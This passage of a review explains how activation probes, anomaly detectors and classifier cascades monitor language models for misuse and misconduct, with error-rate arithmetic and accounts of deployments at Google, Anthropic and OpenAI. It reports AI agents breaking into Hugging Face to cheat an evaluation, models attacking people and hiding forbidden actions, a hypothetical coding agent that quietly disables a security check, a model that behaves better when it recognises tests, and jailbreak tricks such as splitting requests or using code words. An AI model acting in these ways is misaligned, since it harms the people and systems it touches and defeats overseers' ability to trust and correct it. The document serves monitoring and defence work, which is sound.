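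Iris performed worse on unfamiliar data. When the team trained it only on conversations from an automated attack campaign they had run, its partial AUROC was 0.94 on new conversations from that campaign but 0.70 on conversations from real deployments and outside suppliers. Adding conversations from those sources to the training data raised the 0.70 to 0.84. The false positive rate also varied by source, at the same thresholds. Iris flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and about 19% of the harmless conversations from one supplier of attack data, though the 19% estimate is very imprecise. An operator therefore has to measure the false positive rate on the system's own traffic.

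### Probes inside a serving engine

At each step, a serving engine (the software that runs one model for many users) puts the activations for tokens from different conversations into one table, with one row per token. For example, if a step processes three tokens of Anna's prompt and then one token of Ben's answer, the first three rows belong to Anna and the fourth to Ben. In the next step, Ben's token may be in the first row. Khatri's *Undercurrent* reads the engine's schedule at every step and counts through it to work out each row's conversation and position.

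A probe can run inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs as part of generation, so the engine waits for its result and can stop the answer. An asynchronous probe separately scores copies of the activations from a queue. This adds almost no delay, but the result may arrive after the user has read the text.

If an inline probe is slow, the operator can limit the wait, for example to 250 milliseconds. The software then does one of two things when the time runs out:

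- Failing open lets the answer continue unchecked, which suits a monitor of quality.
- Failing closed stops the answer, which suits a safety check where unchecked text would be worse than an interrupted answer.

A broken probe would use up the full time limit at every token it reads. After five timeouts or errors in a row, *Undercurrent* therefore logs a warning and returns the probe to the default setting, which has no time limit. The fallback then no longer applies, so an operator who relies on failing closed has to watch for that warning.

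In vLLM, a widely used serving engine, even a short wait for one probe delays every conversation in the batch. The engine checks for cancelled requests only between steps, so it generates at least one more token after the one that caused the alarm. If that token completes a command, the system that executes the agent's tool calls must also wait for the probe's result before running it.

The operator of an asynchronous probe has to decide what happens when the queue is full. Khatri tested this with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token. When the software discarded the activations that didn't fit, generation ran at normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of all activations. When the software waited for space, the probe processed every activation and throughput fell by 53%. Discarding activations may be acceptable for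 a monitor that tracks gradual changes, but it is riskier for one meant to detect a harmful passage of ten tokens.

Alfano and colleagues measured how much a complete system slows generation on modern hardware. They ran Beam on four graphics processors in SGLang, another serving engine, and held back each token until its score had arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, Iris reduced total throughput by 0.6% when it had a fifth processor to itself, though throughput per processor fell by more because of the extra processor. When Iris instead shared one of the four processors, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

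### Anomaly detection and rules

The probes so far need examples of the harm they are meant to detect. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use only 200 ordinary examples and measure how far a new prompt departs from them. At the last token of the prompt, they take the change δ_ℓ from each layer to the next, as Damirchi and colleagues did to judge answers, and score each layer by

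s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ contain the mean and standard deviation of each number in δ_ℓ over the ordinary examples, and each number is divided by its own standard deviation. Suppose δ_ℓ has two numbers, both with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 2 and 0.1. A change of (2, 0.5) becomes (1, 5), which gives a score of 5.1. The second number changed less but contributes more to the score because it normally varies very little.

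The method then standardises the layer scores into a vector z and combines them:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

The matrix P is the inverse of the layer scores' estimated covariance, so it accounts for which layers usually vary together. The monitor blocks the prompt if D exceeds a threshold set to give false alarms on 10% of ordinary examples.

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger activates. An average of 0.7% to 1.3% of triggered attacks got past the monitor on three of the four models, and 4.2% did on Llama-3-8B. These averages leave out one failure on each of two models, where the backdoored model misbehaved even without the trigger. Including them raises the averages from 1.3% to 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 4.2% to 9.4% for Llama-3-8B. The monitor also caught every unrelated text instruction hidden in an email or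 a coding question.

In the backdoor tests, however, the monitor flagged 12% to 16% of harmless prompts, which is too many for automatic blocking in most products. Calibration on ordinary examples of general instructions also did not carry over to emails or code. The monitor detects unusual processing, which a harmless but unfamiliar request can cause as much as an attack can. It is more useful where the traffic is uniform, or as a supplement that might catch a kind of misuse for which nobody has examples.

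Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, make the alarm more specific by combining several readings. They trained a small recurrent network to recognise 23 elements of behaviour, such as making threats, building trust or discussing payment. An operator then writes rules over these elements. The rule for phishing, in which someone tricks people into giving away information, is

creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

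An element counts as present once it has appeared at any token in the conversation. Changing a rule requires no new training as long as the elements stay the same. A reviewer can see which elements caused an alarm. The network added 0.21 milliseconds per token on Mistral-7B, an increase of less than 1%.

Across nine kinds of misuse, the rules had an average false positive rate of almost zero on harmless conversations about related subjects, compared with 7% for a classifier trained directly on each kind of misuse. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and these test conversations, which may make the task easier. The same system flagged 0.8% of conversations in one outside collection and 8.8% in another.

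Some of the rules are also broad. The election propaganda rule requires only "creating content" and "electoral politics", so a student asking for help with an essay about voting could trigger it. In long conversations, elements from unrelated passages can together match a rule. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) compares the rules to those that security teams share for Snort and YARA, two tools for detecting attacks and malicious files, and describes GAVEL as still a research project.

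### When nearly every alarm is false

An alarm's usefulness depends heavily on how common harm is. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In a hypothetical million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a probe that catches 93% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 93 real alarms and 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 false ones. About one alarm in 540 would be real.

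A lower false positive rate helps more than better detection. If the probe caught all 100 harmful exchanges, about one alarm in 500 would be real. Suppose instead that it still caught 93 but wrongly flagged only 0.56% of harmless exchanges, which is Iris's rate on ordinary coding sessions. It would then raise about 5,600 false alarms, and one alarm in 61 would be real.

A second stage can reduce the false alarms further. Suppose the 50,088 flagged exchanges go to a text monitor that confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are also illustrative.

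| Stage | Exchanges it reads | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 93 | 49,995 | 1 in 540 |
| Text monitor | 50,088 | about 84 | about 500 | 1 in 7 |

People could review about 584 alarms but hardly 50,000, and the text monitor has to process only 5% of the traffic. But the system misses about nine more harmful exchanges, because a cascade that requires both stages to flag an exchange can't catch any that the first stage misses.

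The calculation assumes that the text monitor is as accurate on flagged exchanges as on others. But the harmless exchanges that a probe wrongly flags will often be those that look most like attacks, such as a security engineer's test of a payment server. If the text monitor wrongly confirmed 5% of them instead of 1%, about 2,500 false alarms would remain and one alarm in 31 would be real. An operator therefore has to test the text monitor on exchanges that the probe has flagged.

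The rarity of harmful exchanges also matters for the upper threshold in the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested. The probe raises an alarm by itself when an exchange scores above this threshold. If one harmless exchange in 10,000 did so, a million exchanges would produce about 100 false alarms, as many as there are harmful exchanges in total. Unless the operator has measured that rate on a very large sample of real traffic, it is safer to send the highest scores to the second stage as well.

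## Activation readings in deployed systems

By late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all using activation probes outside the laboratory, some to detect misuse and others to detect misconduct. Misuse is harm that a user asks for, such as help with a weapon, while misconduct is harm that nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task the user wanted done honestly. An agent that wipes a database is being misused if an intruder told it to, but it commits misconduct if it does so to hide its own mistake.

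Operators have to respond differently to misuse by a user and misbehaviour by the model. Someone who misuses a model can reword a refused request and try again, so the operator has to withhold the answer and expect the next attempt to look different. When an agent misbehaves, the user is usually innocent, and stopping one action doesn't fix the model, which may do the same thing to other users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate measures for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI tests models used inside the company for misalignment and monitors them closely, and once a model is released it also has to guard against misuse.

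### Misuse probes at Google and Anthropic

Google's probes check for cyberattack requests in Gemini. They draw on experiments by Kramár and colleagues with cascades that combine a probe and a language model. Anthropic published a similar design, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in the same month, January 2026. The monthly research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) paired the two papers because both reduced errors and cost by combining probes with classifiers.

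Anthropic's system guards against jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in its name is a list of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic uses them to generate training examples for the classifiers.

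According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It checked requests and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others had Claude replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words such as "food flavorings". Such an answer looks harmless without the request that set up the code. A classifier that evaluated both together more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers, but it needed 50% more computation.

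The cascade keeps the computation manageable. A linear probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier to make the final judgement. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal.

The original system increased compute use by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The new one increases compute use by about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the new system's two figures are for different models, they may not describe the same deployment.

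A rough calculation shows how selective the first probe has to be. The cost of a cascade is

total cost = cost of the probe + share escalated × cost of the second stage

If the second stage used as much compute as the classifier that reads both sides, it would add about 36% (23.7% × 1.5) to the compute for each exchange it checked. A total overhead of 1% would then mean that fewer than 3% of exchanges reached it.

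In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different queries. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but one in 198,000 isn't the rate at which it misses harmful requests. Many attempts were probably variations on the same idea, and anyone who finds a working attack can use it repeatedly.

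Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its output. Google's experiments give less support to this, since attacks rewritten as stories fooled the rolling-window probe more often than they fooled a prompted language model. Both companies found that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes, which is enough reason to combine them.

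### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system for catching misconduct by agents at work inside the company:

1. Activation probes screen the agents' activity.
2. A language model reviews the activity that the probes flag, along with a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.
3. An investigating agent examines suspicious cases in more depth, and a further automated investigation can follow.
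4. People decide how to respond, ideally before an incident gets worse.

The random sample lets the company estimate how much misconduct the probes miss. If the reviewer saw only flagged activity, the company could count false alarms but would never learn about misconduct that the probes scored as harmless. With a 5% sample, each case found among the unflagged activity represents about 20 such cases.

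Suppose that in one month the probes flag 140 real cases and the reviewer finds three more in the 5% sample of unflagged activity. The estimated number of missed cases is 3 / 0.05 = 60, so the probes caught about 140 out of 200, or 70%. With only three cases, this estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175 missed cases, which puts the share caught between 44% and 92%. Even if the sample contained no cases, there could be as many as 60 in the unflagged activity. The estimate also leaves out anything the reviewer fails to recognise, such as a lie that the probes don't flag and the reviewer mistakes for an honest answer.

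SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much an earlier version of the monitor missed in real traffic. That version had found cases that OpenAI thought would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the company used them to improve its safeguards and the model's standing instructions. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code.

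OpenAI now tests the system in several ways, each with a different weakness. Recorded incidents are realistic but include only misconduct that somebody has already noticed. Simulated attacks can cover rarer behaviour but may be easier to recognise than real ones. Audits of current internal traffic can find cases the monitor missed. In red-teaming, people or other models try to get past the monitor.

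People are still needed at the end of this process. A study summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier* found that automated auditors could catch models that openly sabotaged their work, but catching subtle sabotage also required people to read the transcripts.

### Goodfire's monitors for open models

A monitor that looks only for harmful requests can miss misconduct that no user requested. In July 2026, according to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. No user had asked them to attack the company.

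Goodfire presents its probes as a way to catch reward hacking in real time and at scale. Goodfire built them for open models, so any company that hosts Kimi K3, for example, could run a probe without the developer's help. The host would first have to test the probes on its own traffic, because Goodfire's evidence comes mainly from benchmarks.

### What an alarm can set off

A probe's score has no effect until the operator specifies a response to it. Weak evidence can justify a response that does little harm when the alarm is false, but a response that interferes with the user's work needs much better evidence.

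| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Storage and some loss of privacy | Very low |
| Escalate to another monitor | Extra computation | Low |
| Ask a person for approval | The person's time and attention | Low, if requests are rare enough for people to take seriously |
| Pause the task | Delay | Moderate, and higher for urgent work |
| Block the answer or action | The user loses legitimate help | High, with error rates measured on real traffic |
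| Steer the model | The answer may get worse without the user knowing | High, with evidence that the model uses the direction |

For responses that stop harm directly, the required confidence follows from the costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that the response prevents if it is, and C the cost of the response if the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile on average if

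pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

In the earlier example of an agent about to send $40,000 to a supplier, suppose that asking an employee to approve the payment costs $5 of working time and blocking an honest payment costs $500 in late fees and apologies. Asking is worthwhile if at least one alarm in about 8,000 is real, while blocking requires at least one in 81. If one alarm in 540 is real, as calculated earlier for a probe used alone, the operator should ask but not block. If a text monitor then confirms the alarm, the chance that it is real rises to one in seven, and blocking is justified.

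This assumes that the employee notices forged invoices. After hundreds of honest payments, they may start approving requests without reading them. If they caught only one forged payment in 20, asking would prevent an average loss of $2,000 per real alarm instead of $40,000. With one real alarm in 540, that is about $3.70 per alarm, less than the $5 it costs to ask. The operator also can't use the probe's score as p, because the share of alarms that are real depends on how common forged invoices are.

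Steering is the hardest response to justify because it may worsen an answer without the user noticing, whereas a user whose request is blocked can complain or rephrase it. Activation capping limits this damage by correcting only activations below a minimum, but a minimum set on English text would alter ordinary answers in other languages. An operator would therefore need to test the intervention on harmless requests as carefully as on harmful ones.

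### A refused student and a disabled security check

A toxicology student asks Claude how certain pesticides affect the nerves of farm workers, and the classifiers wrongly flag it as a question about chemical weapons. The student gets no answer, perhaps loses an hour, and may not know which words caused the refusal. If this keeps happening, the student will probably switch to another product, possibly one with weaker safeguards.

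An average refusal rate of 0.05% can hide frequent false alarms for some users. If refusals were spread evenly, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day would be refused about once every 40 days. But if all the refusals fell on the 1% of messages that concern toxicology and related subjects, 5% of those messages would be refused, and someone who sends 50 of them a day would be refused two or three times a day. Operators should therefore measure false alarms separately for the professions whose legitimate work looks most like misuse.

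A missed case does more damage to the operator than a false alarm. Suppose a company's coding agent disables a security check to make its program pass, doesn't mention it, and gets a low score from the probe. Weeks later, an engineer finds the gap. The company then has to repair the program, find out whether anyone exploited the gap, and check the agent's other work for similar changes. If it kept neither transcripts nor activations, it may never learn why the agent disabled the check.

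A 5% random sample would have had only a 5% chance of including this one act. If the agent had done the same thing in 14 separate sessions, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. For 45 sessions, it would be 90%. Random sampling is therefore useful for discovering repeated behaviour, but it is unlikely to stop a single disastrous act. For irreversible actions, such as large payments or changes to security settings, the operator needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on a probe, such as denying the agent permission to take them.

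### Keeping a probe accurate

A probe's weights refer to particular positions in one model's activations, so they are usually meaningless for a model with a different architecture. The probe may also become unreliable when the developer retrains the same model, and the developer can't know in advance whether it will. Zhao and colleagues found that their harmfulness signal largely survived retraining, but deception probes did much worse on models trained to lie.

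A uniform shift in activations can make a probe's alarm threshold unreliable without changing how well the probe ranks cases. Suppose a probe for flattery uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 4.5, and retraining adds 2 to the first number of every activation. Every score then rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A blunt answer that used to score 3.5 now scores 4.7 and raises a false alarm. The AUROC stays the same because all scores rose equally, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would miss the problem.

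After each retraining, the developer has to run labelled examples through the new model, measure both error rates again, and set a new threshold or train a new probe. The developer can reuse the old examples because their labels describe the text and so remain valid. But running the old model's transcripts through the new one shows only how it reads them, so to test a probe for misconduct, the developer also needs transcripts that the new model wrote. A company that monitors many open models has to repeat this work for each one, including versions that its customers have modified.

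Attackers change their methods too. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many jailbreaks as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside attacks on its biological-weapons classifiers. Automated attacks make it practical to retest the classifiers after every change, although they may miss the same weaknesses as the people who designed them.

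Training a model against its monitor can make the monitor less informative. OpenAI's policy is not to grade its models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning. It has accidentally graded this reasoning in some training runs and found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It is improving its processes to prevent further accidents. OpenAI also aims to monitor its agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing. For a probe, a cautious version of this policy would use its alarms to find and repair faulty training tasks but keep its scores out of the reward.

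### What interpretability should deliver

None of these systems requires anyone to understand the whole model. A linear probe can detect a weapons request even if nobody knows how the earlier layers computed the direction it reads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, disagree about whether this partial knowledge is enough.

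In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose a safety problem, find a "proxy task" that measures progress on it in current models, and try the simplest methods first. Engels and Kramár, two members of the team, also worked on the Gemini probes.

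The main example Nanda and colleagues give comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as anything they got from sparse autoencoders. The 8% may not be the model's true rate either, since subtracting a direction can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues consider ruling these out a core difficulty of such work.

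Nanda and colleagues also give sparse autoencoders as their main example of slow progress. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks rebuild activations from few features, but found it hard to tell what the improvements were good for. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected probes on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Tatsat and Shater found something similar with tool-using agents, where probes on raw activations predicted the risk tier better than probes on sparse features, even on an outside benchmark. Nanda and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

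They also doubt that complete reverse-engineering is within reach. Rebuilding activations from features leaves errors, and there is no sign that these will disappear. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which obscures what the removed part did. Agents are even harder to analyse because their behaviour depends on long sequences of sampled text and tool results. The team doesn't rule out success and calls ambitious work "one bet among several".

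One weakness of the pragmatic approach is that a proxy task can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. A lie detector that reacts only to written admissions would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail on careful deception. Nanda and colleagues give this example themselves and recommend that researchers regularly try to break their own tests. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that mostly supports their approach, objects that they don't explain who should do this, when or how. The concern seems justified, because several deception probes looked excellent until somebody built a stricter test.

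*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more strongly that projects judged by a practical measure will survive if they improve it, whether or not they explain anything. These projects also have to compete with methods that never look inside the model and often need fewer resources. The paper gives natural language autoencoders as an example of failure, because their descriptions can be false and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given claim. Both faults are real, but the verdict is too harsh, because the descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data. A proxy task can also test understanding directly, for instance by having researchers predict how a small change to the prompt will alter the model's behaviour.

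The best argument for continuing to seek full understanding of a model is that probes can't be relied on to find dangers nobody has seen yet. A developer may want assurance that a new model has no harmful goal of any kind, but without labelled examples of an unknown goal, nobody can train a probe for it or measure how often a probe would miss it. An account of how the model chooses its actions could in principle reveal such a goal. It could also explain why a probe works on one set of prompts and fails on another. Some researchers, including some at OpenAI, therefore still pursue full understanding.

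However, a mostly complete account might not provide this assurance, because the harmful goal could be in the unexplained part. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether researchers can get close enough to a complete account before developers need it. For a cyberattack probe in use today, measured error rates are more useful than a theory that may take decades to develop.

Anthropic moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, built by breaking them into understandable components, but now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning has become less useful as evidence, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing anything down than earlier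 Claude models could.

Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know why a model acted as it did, and its transcript may not show this. Lindsey's team now works on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalises, which could help explain misconduct that no existing probe was built to detect.
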